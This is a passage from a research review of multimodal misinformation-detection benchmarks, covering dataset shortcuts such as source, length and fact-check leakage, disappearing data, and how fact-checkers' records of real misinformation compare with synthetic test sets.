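For the invented caption about firefighters on a flooded street in York, a reverse image search with the true photo would probably find the newspaper's page and the same caption, so the similarity would be close to 1. A search with the substitute photo from Calgary would find captions about Calgary, and the similarity would be much lower.

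So far this resembles a real check, since a fact-checker would also want to know where else the photo had appeared. But a truthful eyewitness who posts a new photo of the flood could get low scores, because there is no earlier article to match. Someone who takes the newspaper's photo and changes "York" to "Leeds" in the caption would get high scores, because the rest of the caption still matches.

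On VERITE, MUSE scored 80.5% at separating true pairs from out-of-context ones, but only 51.2% at separating true pairs from miscaptioned ones. It caught 12.4% of the miscaptioned photos. The false captions were more similar to the retrieved text than the true captions were (median similarity 0.46 versus 0.32), possibly because web pages that spread or debunk a rumour repeat its wording.

VERITE therefore still has the shortcut, even though it starts from real claims. The 80.5% comes from the half of the test in which the researchers had supplied the wrong photos, and similarity to an image on the web is again one of the most useful clues. On this half, a more elaborate detector from the same paper fell from 81.0% to 71.0% without the six similarity scores.

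Some of MUSE's success on NewsCLIPpings requires no search, since the similarity between photo and caption alone gave an accuracy of 80.7%. This is surprising because Luo and colleagues had chosen the mismatched photos so that comparing CLIP scores would do no better than chance. Their precaution probably worked only for the version of CLIP that they used, so the shortcut may still work for other models. In the 2023 comparison, replacing a smaller version of CLIP with a larger one raised a detector's accuracy on the balanced set from 65.7% to 77.1%.

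### The same method on posts from X

X-POSE consists of real posts with labels from Community Notes. People describe events in their own words in these posts, so a search usually has no original caption to find. Papadopoulos and colleagues retrained MUSE on X-POSE, and it scored a macro-F1 of 53.4%. When they trained it on older posts and tested it on newer ones, it scored 49.4%. The earlier scores are accuracies, but all these tests are roughly balanced, so the difference in metric can't explain a fall of this size.

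Noisy labels may account for some of it. On posts with cleaner labels, where at least 90% of raters had found the note helpful, MUSE improved only slightly, to 57.3%. TRENT, the best detector in the study, compares the post with the evidence more closely, and it rose from 63.1% to 70.8% on the same posts.

X-POSE may have shortcuts of its own. TRENT's score fell from 63.1% to 57.6% without the photos, which the researchers take as a sign that unimodal shortcuts don't dominate. But with no outside evidence to check the post against, it still scored 59.2%. If guessing gets about 50%, TRENT kept roughly 70% of its advantage over guessing. Removing the evidence doesn't show whether TRENT notices genuine conflicts between photo and text or has learned which topics and styles tend to go with misleading posts.

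### Fact-checks as evidence in Factify 2

*Factify 2* (Suryavardan, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) contains 50,000 claims, each paired with a document that a detector should compare with it. Both the claim and the document include an image. The pairs are divided equally among five categories. The document supports the claim in two of them, is insufficient in another two, and contradicts the claim in the fifth, "Refute".

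Most claims in the first four categories are tweets from news outlets, paired with news articles. For "Refute", the researchers relied largely on the fact-checking sites Snopes, Factly and Boom, and used the fact-check as the document. A detector can do well on this category by learning to recognise a fact-check, without checking whether it contradicts the claim.

*Findings of Factify 2* (Suryavardan, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which nine teams submitted results on the dataset. Eight of them scored between 98.5% and 100% on the "Refute" category. The organisers' baseline, a fairly simple model, scored 98.8% on that category but only 65.0% overall, compared with 81.8% for the winner.

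The winner's overall score is lower than all five of its category scores, which can't happen if the overall score is an average of ordinary F1 scores. The numbers fit a calculation that counts the items a team missed in each category but ignores its false alarms. If so, a score of 100% means that a team found every refuted claim, which is still remarkable given that the same team often confused the other categories.

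The organisers suggest that fact-checks differ in style from news articles. Their word counts support this, with social media terms common in the "Refute" category and politics and Covid dominating the others. The two top teams also gave their detectors text length as an input. Length could help to identify a type of document, but it is not evidence of whether a claim is true.

For the other categories, Suryavardan and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a program that measures how similar two sentences are, to decide whether two tweets reported the same news. They put pairs scoring above a threshold in the "support" categories. A detector that also uses Sentence-BERT, as the baseline and the runner-up did, is therefore partly recalculating the label.

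Fact-checks can also enter a dataset by accident, through web searches. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022), Glockner, Hou and Gurevych looked for such leaks in text-only datasets by searching for telltale phrases and the web addresses of fact-checkers. Their method also wrongly flags some texts, such as fact-checks of other claims about the same event and articles that merely complain about "fake news".

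*Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) describes a classifier trained on 91,632 articles to recognise fact-checks and unreliable sources. The paper applies it to the evidence in five datasets, including Factify, NewsCLIPpings+ and VERITE, and reports worrying amounts of leaked or unreliable material in some of them. Blocking fact-checking sites is an easy first step against leaks, but news sites often report the same verdicts.

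### Bias in individual samples

The tests so far measure bias across a whole dataset. In November 2025, Lin and colleagues tried to measure it sample by sample, so that dataset builders could remove items whose labels can be guessed without checking the claim. They used MMFakeBench and Fakeddit, a large collection of Reddit posts with weak labels.

Three annotators first judged 300 samples from each. They considered most of them balanced, meaning that neither the image nor the text dominated:

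| Judgement | Fakeddit | MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Image dominates | 15% | 13% |
| Balanced | 75% | 74% |
| Text dominates | 10% | 13% |

The researchers then tried to automate the judgement. One of their three methods adapts the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among players. It uses three detectors, which see the image, the text or both. Let V be the number of inputs a detector received if its answer was correct, and zero if it was wrong. The credits are

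credit(image) = ½ [V(image) + V(both) − V(text)]

credit(text) = ½ [V(text) + V(both) − V(image)]

If the image-only and combined detectors are correct but the text-only detector is wrong, the image gets ½(1 + 2 − 0) = 1.5 and the text gets ½(0 + 2 − 1) = 0.5, which indicates an image bias under this method.

Subtracting one formula from the other leaves V(image) − V(text), so the combined detector's answer doesn't affect the result. The method counts a sample as balanced whenever the two single-input detectors are both right or both wrong. But if both are right, either the image or the text is enough on its own, and a multimodal benchmark should avoid such samples.

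One of the other two methods traces how strongly each input influences a vision-language model. The other estimates how the answer would change without particular parts of the image or text. A majority vote among all three methods agreed with the annotators on 79.3% of the Fakeddit samples and 83.3% of the MMFakeBench samples. A program that always answered "balanced" would agree about 75% of the time, so the vote was only modestly better. With different detectors, agreement fell as low as 68.3% and 60.0%.

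Human annotators can't show whether a detector needs both the photo and the words, so it has to be trained and tested on the text or the image alone. In the VERITE experiments, a text-only network reached 90.9% on Fakeddit's own test set and an image-only one reached 90.1%, compared with 95.1% for both together. People may think they need both to judge a post, while a detector picks up something about the style of the subreddit it came from.

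### From synthetic training pairs to real claims

Researchers often train a detector on synthetic samples and then test it on more samples from the same process. The VERITE paper includes a direct comparison with COSMOS. These are the results for one network with both image and text, after training on five different sets:

| How the false training pairs were made | Accuracy on the same kind of pairs | Accuracy on COSMOS |
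|---|---|---|
| Random swaps within a topic | 96.5% | 51.1% |
| NewsCLIPpings, by caption similarity | 84.0% | 50.8% |
| Random name swaps within a topic | 91.0% | 54.1% |
| Name swaps between similar pairs | 70.4% | 53.6% |
| CHASMA, without repeated captions | 94.1% | 66.9% |

A high score on familiar pairs doesn't predict a high score on COSMOS. Random swaps gave the best result on familiar pairs (middle column) and almost the worst on COSMOS (last column). The 2023 comparison of 18 training sets found much the same. Its best multimodal detector caught only 41.9% of the false pairs, even after training on a mixture of mismatched photos and swapped names.

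COSMOS probably overstates the failure somewhat, because a detector that has learned to spot mismatches can do little with a false claim beside a decorative picture. CHASMA's lead on COSMOS may come more from the wording of the claims than from checking them, since the text-only network did even better after the same training.

The VERITE team created CHASMA to make training data more realistic. It pairs a genuine news photo with a misleading caption from Fakeddit that resembles the photo or its true caption. People wrote these captions, so they have the exaggeration and irony that name swaps lack. The team checked 100 of the pairs and judged 73 to be multimodal misinformation. Another six were true by accident, such as a photo of firefighters near a fire with the caption "Firemen battling a blaze".

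Adding CHASMA to the training data raised accuracy on the three-way VERITE test from 47.7% to 52.1%. The improvement came from the true and out-of-context pairs. The share of miscaptioned photos that the network identified fell slightly, from 35.2% to 33.4%, even though CHASMA was meant to imitate them.

### When better training captions helped

The captions that LLaVA wrote for the 2025 dataset MisCaption This! gave a clearer improvement. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained the same detectors on these captions, on name swaps and on CHASMA, then tested them on VERITE's true and miscaptioned pairs. Their best detector scored 66.0% with the LLaVA captions, 61.2% with name swaps and 59.8% with CHASMA. Three older detectors also did best with the LLaVA captions, so the benefit wasn't limited to one design.

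There are two reasons for caution about the 66.0%. The researchers made four versions of the LLaVA dataset and kept the one that scored highest on VERITE, which gave it an advantage over the other training sets. They also used the two-class test in which captions are no longer balanced. The text-only network in the VERITE paper had scored 64.8% on that test, so a detector could score close to 66.0% from the wording alone.

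On the three-way test, training with the LLaVA captions changed the kind of mistakes the detector made more than the number. Overall accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 53.2% after training on CHASMA and NewsCLIPpings. The detector identified more of the miscaptioned photos (58.6%, up from 18.1%) but recognised fewer of the true pairs (58.6%, down from 89.6%). A newsroom with time to review every alert might accept more false alarms to catch more miscaptioned photos, but a platform that labels posts automatically probably wouldn't.

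The same paper shows why a synthetic test is a poor guide even for choosing synthetic training data. The researchers trained two detectors on the four versions of the dataset, with seven settings for removing overlong captions. Accuracy on the synthetic test was highest when they removed no captions, while accuracy on VERITE was highest with a fairly strict length limit. Across the settings, the correlation between the two scores was −0.29 for one detector and −0.17 for the other. These correlations are too weak to show that a higher synthetic score predicts lower accuracy on VERITE, but they give no reason to expect higher accuracy either.

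Synthetic samples can therefore be useful for training even when they are unsuitable for the final test. They can also serve as controls within a test. VERITE's substitute photos, for example, stop a detector from relying on the caption. For the same reason, the Factify organisers suggest adding synthetic fake news to the "Refute" category, where real fact-checks had made the answer too easy. But benchmarks should report results for these controls separately. A single average would have hidden that MUSE caught 70.8% of VERITE's researcher-made mismatches but only 12.4% of the captions from real rumours.

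## What surveys of the datasets find: topics, languages and missing files

Controlled experiments have exposed shortcuts in a handful of datasets, including COSMOS, NewsCLIPpings and Factify 2. A 2026 survey by Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues covers many more datasets in less depth. They had repeatedly run into missing images, incompatible labels and evidence that revealed the verdict while trying to build a fact-checking system, and they wrote the survey to help others avoid these problems.

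### How they chose the datasets

They began with the datasets cited in earlier surveys, then followed citations from paper to paper until they found nothing new. This method favours older, well-known datasets, so they also searched Google Scholar for papers published after 2023, using phrases such as "multimodal fake news dataset". They found about 65 candidate papers. After they dropped datasets from before 2019 and any that weren't really multimodal, 32 papers remained that together introduce 39 datasets.

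The number 39 is slightly generous, because some of the datasets are close relatives. NewsBag counts as three, for example, and CHASMA as two. These are the main counts:

| Feature | Datasets (out of 39) |
|---|---|
| One language only | 34 (87%) |
| English included | 33 (85%) |
| Evidence supplied with the claims | 13 (33%) |
| Video | 4 (10%) |
| No restriction on topic | 23 (59%) |
| Politics | 11 (28%) |
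| Covid-19 | 6 (15%) |
| Health in general | 5 (13%) |

The last three rows include any dataset that lists the subject, even if it also covers others. Twitter-COMMs, for instance, is one of the six on Covid-19 but also covers climate change and military vehicles.

Of the 13 datasets with evidence, only six include images in both the claims and the evidence. Three of the four video datasets use YouTube, and the fourth, which uses recordings of French television, is the only one with audio. Two-thirds of the 39 datasets use two-way labels such as "real" or "fake". *Video Misinformation Detection* (Braun, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) criticises such labels because they hide which kinds of deception a detector can catch.

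### Narrow topics, narrow sources and few languages

Some datasets cover a single subject. Four are about Covid-19, including one on the conspiracy theory that links the disease to 5G. Others are about one vote, such as the 2016 US or 2022 French presidential election, or Chile's constitutional process. Two Italian datasets cover the war in Ukraine, and FakeClaim and WarClaim cover the Israel-Hamas war that began in 2023. A detector trained on one subject may learn words that are of little use on other subjects. *FineFake* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "vaccine" and "side-effect", which are common in false health stories but rare in business news.

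A dataset can also cover many subjects but draw on one source. Fakeddit comes entirely from Reddit. TamperedNews comes from a single news archive, BreakingNews, according to *A Review of Web Infodemic Analysis and Detection Trends across Multi-modalities* (2021).

Zhou and colleagues built FineFake to address both problems, with 16,909 items on six topics from eight platforms. But they started from Snopes and followed its links to posts and articles elsewhere, so a rumour that Snopes never investigated was unlikely to be included, whichever platform it was on.

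Fact-checkers also link to some platforms far more than others. *AMUSED* (2020) describes a collection of posts gathered through such links. Most came from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, only three from Pinterest, and none from Gab, Snapchat or the Indian platform ShareChat. *MMMMM*, the 2026 paper that lists 25 mechanisms of deception, instead uses posts with Community Notes, partly because these include misinformation that fact-checkers might overlook. However, all of these posts are from X.

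Of the 39 datasets, 28 are in English only. Six are in one other language: two in Italian and one each in French, German, Spanish and Chinese. The other five are multilingual, but three of those are about a single event, either Covid-19 or the Israel-Hamas war, and a fourth, MR2, has only English and Chinese. MuMiN, with 41 languages, is the only dataset in the survey that is broad in both language and topic.

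A dataset's language doesn't determine which regions it covers. Factify 2 is in English but covers both Indian and American politics. A detector that does well on American claims in English could still fail on Indian ones.

### When the source gives away the label

Narrowness is most harmful when a dataset's true and false items come from different sources. *r/Fakeddit* (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019) contains more than a million posts from 22 subreddits, which are themed forums on Reddit. Every post in a subreddit has the same label. Such labels are called weak because they are inferred from the source without checking each item.

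Eight of the subreddits count as true, including "mildlyinteresting", where people post real photos with accurate captions. The other 14 count as some kind of fake. All the "manipulated content" comes from the comments in one subreddit, "photoshopbattles", where users compete to edit a picture in amusing ways. Satire from The Onion also counts as fake.

A detector can therefore get the right answer by recognising the subreddit. Nakamura and colleagues tried to prevent this by deleting telltale words such as "PsBattle", but each subreddit's subject and style remain. Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues found that the edited pictures and "mildlyinteresting" are the two largest groups in the dataset, and that nearly all the items within each group share a label. A high score may mean only that a detector can tell Photoshop contest entries from everyday photos, neither of which were meant to deceive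 anyone.

Other datasets have the same weakness. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that NewsBag takes its true items from the Wall Street Journal and Real News and its false ones from the satirical sites The Onion and The Poke. Fauxtography takes its false items from Snopes and most of its true ones from Reuters' pictures of the year, according to *Exploring the Role of Visual Content in Fake News Detection* (2020). A detector could do well on Fauxtography by recognising professional photojournalism.

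A claim's language can also reveal its label. Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) warn in *M4FC* that most true claims in their ten-language dataset are in English or Portuguese, while some other languages have only false claims. They therefore advise against training on the multilingual version.

### Text length in FineFake

In FineFake, the average text is about 488 characters long in the fake class and 2,446 in the real class. Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues call length a strong predictor of the label. The figures that Zhou and colleagues published for each type of source explain why:

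| Source | Items | Share that are real | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official news sites | 4,353 | 95% | 813 words |
| Social media | 5,000 | 78% | 14 words |
| Snopes | 7,556 | 33% | 19 words |

A long text is almost certainly a news article, and almost all the news articles are real. Length is less useful for classifying the short texts, but a detector might separate Snopes claims from social media posts by their style.

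A program that recognised only the type of source could answer "real" for news sites and social media and "fake" for Snopes. By the published counts, it would correctly label 4,138 + 3,895 + 5,082 = 13,115 of the 16,909 items, or 77.6%. The best detector that Zhou and colleagues tested scored 79.0%, or 80.3% with added background knowledge from Wikidata. These scores are little evidence that the detectors did anything more sophisticated than recognise the source type, though they may have.

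The calculation depends on the published counts, which don't match the released data. Zhou and colleagues report 10,507 real items, but Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues found 7,502 in the version they downloaded. Neither paper explains the difference.

Tests across sources suggest that detectors learn features specific to a platform. Zhou and colleagues trained an older detector, MVAE, on items from either Reddit or CNN. It scored about 80% when tested on the same source, but only about 30%, well below chance, when tested on the other. Changing the topic lowered accuracy less, from between 66% and 74% on the topic MVAE was trained on to between 55% and 67% on others.

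A harder test changed topic and source together. M3FEND, a newer detector, was trained on official news and then tested on Snopes items, where it had an accuracy of 33.4% and an F1, weighted by class size, of 16.7%. A program that always answers "real" would get exactly these scores on a test where 33.4% of the items are real. M3FEND had apparently learned to label news as real because nearly all the news in its training data was true.

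So covering more platforms isn't enough to remove shortcuts, and it can add one if the platforms have very different shares of false items.

### False claims that match their pictures

Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues also looked for a shortcut in how well the text fits the image, which they measured with CLIPScore, a metric based on CLIP's similarity scores. One might expect true items to score higher, since a photo used out of context often doesn't quite fit its caption.

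They could compare the true and false classes in only six datasets, partly because too many images were missing from others. In Fakeddit, the true items did score about five points higher. In FineFake and ReCOVery, a Covid-19 dataset, there was little difference. But in two other Covid-19 datasets, CovID I and CovID II, the false items matched their pictures better than the true ones did.

*Multimedia Fact Checking Datasets*, MUSMA's companion website for the survey, suggests that misleading posts tend to use pictures that strongly reinforce the message, while reliable outlets often use symbolic ones. That is plausible for Covid-19, where a news story about infection rates might have a stock photo of a syringe, but it can't be a general rule because Fakeddit shows the opposite.

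The reversal matters for anyone who trains a detector on one dataset and tests it on another. In NewsCLIPpings, true captions are typically closer to their photos than false ones, so a detector could learn to treat a good match as a sign of truth. On the CovID datasets, it would then be wrong more often than right. The survey includes no test of whether any detector does this.

### Files that have disappeared

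Researchers often publish a list of links or post IDs instead of the images and posts, usually because of copyright, privacy or file size. Users then have to download the material themselves, if it still exists. The table below counts the forms of access MUSMA lists. Some datasets appear in more than one row.

| Form of access | Datasets (out of 39) |
|---|---|
| At least partly available for direct download | 18 |
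| Depends on an outside service, such as X or YouTube | 10 |
| At least partly on request | 6 |
| Requires running the researchers' code | 6 |
| Not available | 5 |

Some datasets that can be downloaded directly, such as VERITE and Fauxtography, include the text but only links to the images. X charges for access to its data, and Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues found the cost too high to examine datasets that depend on it. The five unavailable datasets are ExFaux, COVID5G and the three versions of NewsBag. The NewsBag researchers had planned to release their dataset, but the survey team couldn't get it even after contacting them.

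FakeClaim and WarClaim have lost many entries because videos were deleted or made private. WarClaim's paper reports 2,773 claims, but the survey team could obtain only 2,251. Yet both downloads contained more YouTube items than their papers reported. The two datasets also share 271 false items, nearly all of the 278 false YouTube items in WarClaim, so testing a detector trained on FakeClaim against WarClaim would mostly measure memorization.

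Loss of data can change a benchmark's scores even if the detector stays the same. FakeNewsNet had 432 fake and 622 real political stories, each with a list of tweets. *Credulous Users and Fake News* (2020) reports that a later attempt to collect those tweets found some for 392 of the fake stories but only 407 of the real ones. A program that labels every story "real" would have scored 59.0% on the original set and 50.9% on what was left. Two teams that download such a dataset a year apart may therefore report scores that aren't comparable. In *MuMiN*, Nielsen and McConville (2022) acknowledge this problem with their own dataset, which supplies code to fetch the tweets.

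The effect of missing tweets on a dataset depends on which ones disappear. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (Zubiaga, 2017) collected 30 sets of tweets again and found that the surviving text was still largely representative. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023), however, found that losses varied by topic. In October 2021, 61% of a random sample of tweets from 2020 were still available, but only 15% of those about the QAnon conspiracy theory were, probably because Twitter had suspended 70,000 accounts that promoted it. On controversial topics, the remaining tweets also leaned further to the political left than the original sets.

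Elmas points out that Zubiaga's tweets included uncontroversial events such as the Super Bowl and came from a period when Twitter may have moderated less. Neither study specifically examines misinformation benchmarks, but QAnon is much closer than the Super Bowl to the topics those benchmarks cover.

Fact-checkers' links decay in a similar way. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *AMMeBa*, found that links to misleading posts fail fastest just after the fact-check comes out. They expect more harmful posts to vanish more often, though they didn't measure this. Rothermel and colleagues discarded 52.8% of the fact-checks they processed at one stage because they couldn't obtain the original post. They also excluded long videos and very large files, so not all of those posts had been deleted.

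Archived copies partly solve the problem of missing files. Geng and colleagues don't distribute their images, some of which show violence or identifiable people, but they link to both the originals and copies in the Wayback Machine. They left out videos because fact-checks usually include only a screenshot and platforms have often removed the video.

### Gaps in the survey

The survey includes only one dataset from 2025, a set of 300 news items on Chile's constitutional process. Rothermel and colleagues list 13 other benchmarks that they date to 2025, including XFACTA and M4FC. Twelve of the 13 use a single language, so the survey's finding about language still holds. Three of the 13 include video, compared with four of the survey's 39, so its finding about video may be out of date. The survey leaves out some older datasets too, such as DGM4 and Factify 3M.

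Each dataset counts equally in the percentages, however few people use it. ExFaux, with 263 samples and no public copy, counts as much as NewsCLIPpings, which researchers still use regularly. The percentages therefore describe what researchers have built and may not reflect what they test on.

Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train or test any detectors. A difference in text length gives detectors a possible shortcut, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a detector uses it. The researchers could also examine only datasets they could download, so the datasets that are hardest to obtain have had the least scrutiny.

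### When a narrow dataset is the better choice

Researchers can use narrow datasets to answer some questions that general ones can't. In COVID5G, for example, each label records whether a social media post supports, contradicts or misrepresents the YouTube video it links to. Such labels are useful for studying how a conspiracy theory spreads between platforms, but few general benchmarks have them. A French broadcaster preparing for an election would learn more from the 6,540 hours of French television in STVD-FC than from a million Reddit posts.

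Limiting a dataset to one subject can also remove a shortcut. If the true and false claims are all about the same war, a detector can't use the subject to tell them apart. It has to rely on some other difference, which may or may not be related to whether the claims are true.

The FineFake experiments also give some support for specialised training data. For every platform and topic in the MVAE comparison, the best results came from training on that same platform or topic. However, about 95% of FineFake's official news is real, so unless the researchers balanced the CNN items, always answering "real" would probably have beaten MVAE's 81% on CNN.

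A health ministry that wants to detect vaccine rumours has good reason to use a Covid-19 dataset, but it should first check whether the true and false items come from similar sources and have similar lengths. Average text length differs considerably between the two classes in both CovID I and CovID II, so a detector could do well on either dataset by using length instead of content.

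## What fact-checkers' records show about real misinformation

To judge how closely a benchmark resembles real misinformation, researchers need a record of what people actually post. The largest such record comes from fact-checkers. In a 2023 survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, 60% of fact-checkers used ClaimReview, a markup format for publishing each claim, its verdict and the date in machine-readable form. This lets researchers collect the fact-checks in bulk.

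The most detailed study of these records is *AMMeBa*, by researchers from Google and several fact-checking groups. Its 83 raters, in India and the United States, worked through 135,838 English-language fact-checks published up to November 2023. They accepted each fact-check as correct and recorded how the deception worked.

### How AMMeBa classifies images

The raters first decided whether a claim depended on media. The test was whether removing the picture, video or sound would make the claim incoherent, much less effective or unsupported. A stock photo of a syringe beside a false statistic would fail this test. They then recorded the type of media and, for about 46,600 pairs of a claim and an image, what part the image played in the deception. There are three main kinds:

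| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The claim misstates what the image shows or where it came from | A photo of a Singapore resort, presented as a hotel in Kenya |
| Content | Someone altered the picture or generated it | A shark added to a photo of a flooded subway |
| Text-based | The false claim is written in the image, and any picture is irrelevant | A meme consisting of a false statement about a cancer cure |

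One image can belong to more than one kind, and the first two kinds have subtypes. The photo of the steps in Ottawa would be a context manipulation of location. The subtypes of content manipulation include "manipulated text", which covers false writing that appears to be on an object in the scene.

The context category includes some fake images as well as authentic photos with false captions. If someone Photoshops a picture as satire and other people repost it as real, the main label is context manipulation, because the reposts leave out that it was satire. The size of the category therefore somewhat overstates how often misinformation uses authentic images.

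### The mix up to 2023

About 80% of the claims depended on media, and this share had been fairly stable since 2019. Images were the most common type until 2022, when video began to overtake them. By the end of the study, more than 60% of the media-based claims involved video, or about half of all the claims fact-checkers examined.

Among the images, context manipulations were the most common throughout the period, followed by text-based images and then content manipulations. Dufour and colleagues point out that this order also runs from easiest to hardest to make, since a false context may need only a new caption. They give subtypes for false dates, places, identities and circumstances, but about 40% of the context manipulations fit none of these, including some that misidentified the person who made the image.

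This ranking doesn't cover video. The researchers had planned to classify video and audio in the same detail but found the task too complex. The study therefore doesn't show whether false context is also the most common deception in video, which most media-based claims had come to use.

AI-generated images were rare until the spring of 2023. By November they were nearly as common as conventional Photoshop edits, though both belonged to the smallest of the three kinds. Part of the increase may reflect fact-checkers' interest, which Dufour and colleagues measured by counting how many separate fact-checks each image received. The average for AI-generated images rose sharply in early 2023, when a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and soon fell back to about the level for other edited images. Repeated checks don't inflate the charts of image types, which include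 each image only once, but this interest may have led fact-checkers to examine AI-generated images they would otherwise have ignored.

### Words inside the picture

Software that reads text in pictures detected text in about 80% of the images. Some of the text was incidental, such as a street sign, but the raters found that it was usually relevant to the false claim. In more than half of the context manipulations, the words that gave the false context were in the image itself, so anyone who shares such an image spreads the claim without having to type it.

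That last figure is probably inflated, because the raters required only a weak connection between words and picture. One example is a meme claiming that Republicans had nominated a Black woman to the US Supreme Court. The woman in the photo is a circuit judge who was never nominated, but the claim would be just as false with another photo.

Screenshots of social media posts were especially common, even though most platforms make it easy to share the original post. Dufour and colleagues suggest that people may use them because a screenshot doesn't change when the author edits the post or the platform removes it. Some screenshots preserved genuine news articles as they had appeared before a correction.

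Text and screenshots make detection harder. Reverse image search works best on plain photographs, while a collage or meme may first need cropping so that each picture can be searched separately. Photos of a screen are even harder to check, because photographing the screen can destroy the traces that forensic software looks for. Such photos made up under 5% of the images, and their share was falling.

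### AI-generated media since 2023

Rothermel and colleagues also used ClaimReview records for VERITAS, which covers 54 languages and runs to March 2026. In the data before balancing, the share of AI-generated media rose steadily and passed 25% of claims by the last quarter of 2025, while the share of unaltered media fell. More claims also came with media, especially video. Some of the increase in early 2026 is artificial, because the researchers had improved the software that downloads images and videos.

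The 25% is approximate because language models assigned the labels. When people annotated a sample, they and the models agreed only 72.8% of the time on whether the media were authentic, fabricated or uncertain, compared with 97.5% for the overall verdict. Some cases are ambiguous. For instance, a screenshot of an AI-generated picture can count as authentic under the researchers' definition because it faithfully records what was on the screen. Labelling errors could make any one quarter's figure too high or too low, but are less likely to explain a rise over several years.

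This figure also doesn't continue the series in AMMeBa, which covers only English and gives AI-generated images as a share of content manipulations. The finished VERITAS benchmark can't independently confirm AMMeBa's finding that 80% of claims depend on media, because Rothermel and colleagues used that number to cap the share of media-based claims.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has seen a similar change. It suspected AI in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those from October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). The description of its *What's the harm?* (October 2026) puts false AI-generated content at "nearly a quarter" of everything the charity checks.

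Those figures are hard to reconcile. Full Fact published just over 750 fact-checks and related articles in 2025, or about 63 a month, so 27 would be 43% of the total in an average month. October 2025 may have been unusual, partly because of a wave of false claims about personal freedoms, and Full Fact calls the 2025 comparison anecdotal. The more recent figure is close to the one from VERITAS, which draws on 104 organisations.

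Most of the misinformation in both sets of records therefore still doesn't involve AI-generated media. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) describes a report from the same year in which Full Fact concluded that misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication. That conclusion covers all kinds of information, including statistics, so it doesn't establish that misinformation uses genuine photos more often than fake ones.

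### How much of it could do harm

*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster for the UK AI Security Institute, also examines the possible consequences of such misinformation. It covers 112 items that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. These include videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots, so not all of them are multimodal.

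The researchers classified the items with a model that its developer describes in Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*. It asks three questions in order:

1. Would people who believed the claim seriously misunderstand the situation? A report of an air crash that gets only the type of plane wrong would be "narrowly inaccurate" and go no further.
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? One believer was enough for the armed attack on a Washington pizzeria that followed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, but a damaging boycott takes thousands.
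3. Do those people have the means and motive to act on it, either now or after hearing similar claims repeatedly?

There must also be evidence that similar claims have contributed to the same kind of harm before. The model's second question does not apply to falsehoods that can do harm without anyone believing them, such as clickbait that spreads a computer virus.

The published totals give these results:

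| Classification | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16% |
| Substantively false, with little or no potential for specific harm | 48 | 43% |
| Substantively false, with potential for specific harm | 46 | 41% |

The potential harms fall into eight fields, including violent unrest, financial scams, damage to health and abuse severe enough to affect the victim's health or behaviour. Some items could cause more than one harm. Of the 58 possible outcomes the researchers counted, 39 could affect much or all of society, for example by changing political attitudes. Ten could affect a particular community, such as Jews, Muslims or trans people.

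The 41% applies only to the items studied, not to AI-generated misinformation in general. Full Fact describes the items as a snapshot of examples that shows some of the possible effects, and a different selection could give a very different percentage. The study has no comparison group of conventional misinformation, so it can't show whether AI makes a false claim more harmful. The model also needs more testing. Cunliffe-Jones says getting different fact-checkers to apply it consistently is a challenge, and wants independent researchers to compare its predictions with what actually happens.

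Even so, the study shows a limitation of benchmark scores. About half of the substantively false items had little potential for specific harm, yet a detector's accuracy and macro-F1 rise as much for catching one of these as for catching a fake medical treatment.

### How the benchmarks compare

The table below compares these records with three benchmarks from earlier sections. The percentages for MMFakeBench are shares of its false pairs.

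| | Fact-checkers' records | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE | MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | In over 60% of media-based claims by late 2023 | None | None | None |
| Kind of deception | Mostly false context (images, up to 2023) | Mismatched photos and captions | False captions and mismatched photos | False text 43%, mismatched pairs 43%, false images 14% |
| AI-generated media | Over 25% of claims by late 2025 | No such category | No such category | In some pairs |
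| Where the words are | Text in about 80% of images, usually relevant | Separate caption | Separate caption | Separate text |

All of the false pairs in NewsCLIPpings put a genuine photo in the wrong context, which was the most common kind of image deception in the records. They differ from real misinformation in how they look and why they were made. Dufour and colleagues say of COSMOS and a similar video dataset that shuffled pairs technically count as context manipulations but lack the intent and careful selection of real examples. The same is largely true of NewsCLIPpings, although its software does look for plausible photos.

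Where a claim appears in a post may affect how hard it is for a detector to check. A detector built for NewsCLIPpings receives a clean photo and a complete caption, but a real post may be a screenshot containing the false claim, with a comment such as "Unbelievable!" above it. The detector would have to read the claim from the image before checking it. None of the three benchmarks is designed to test that step.

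Video is the clearest gap. Only five of the 23 earlier benchmarks in Rothermel and colleagues' list include it, and of those, three consist mostly of synthetic samples and two have no images. Leaving out AI-generated media made little difference to a benchmark's realism in 2021, but X-POSE, from 2026, excludes them too and so misses a substantial part of what fact-checkers now deal with.

### Why the records are not a random sample

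These records cover only the claims that fact-checkers examined, and fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of the false claims that circulate. They tend to choose claims that are spreading widely, could do harm and can be checked with the available evidence.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *s* be the share of misinformation that uses AI-generated media, and let fact-checkers be *k* times as likely to pick such an item as any other. Its share of their records is then

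share in records = *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

A 25% share of AI-generated media in fact-checkers' records could result from very different true shares. If AI-generated media make up 10% of misinformation and fact-checkers are three times as likely to pick them as other misinformation, their share in the records is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%. It is also 25% if the true share is 40% and fact-checkers are half as likely to pick them, perhaps because many are obvious or trivial.

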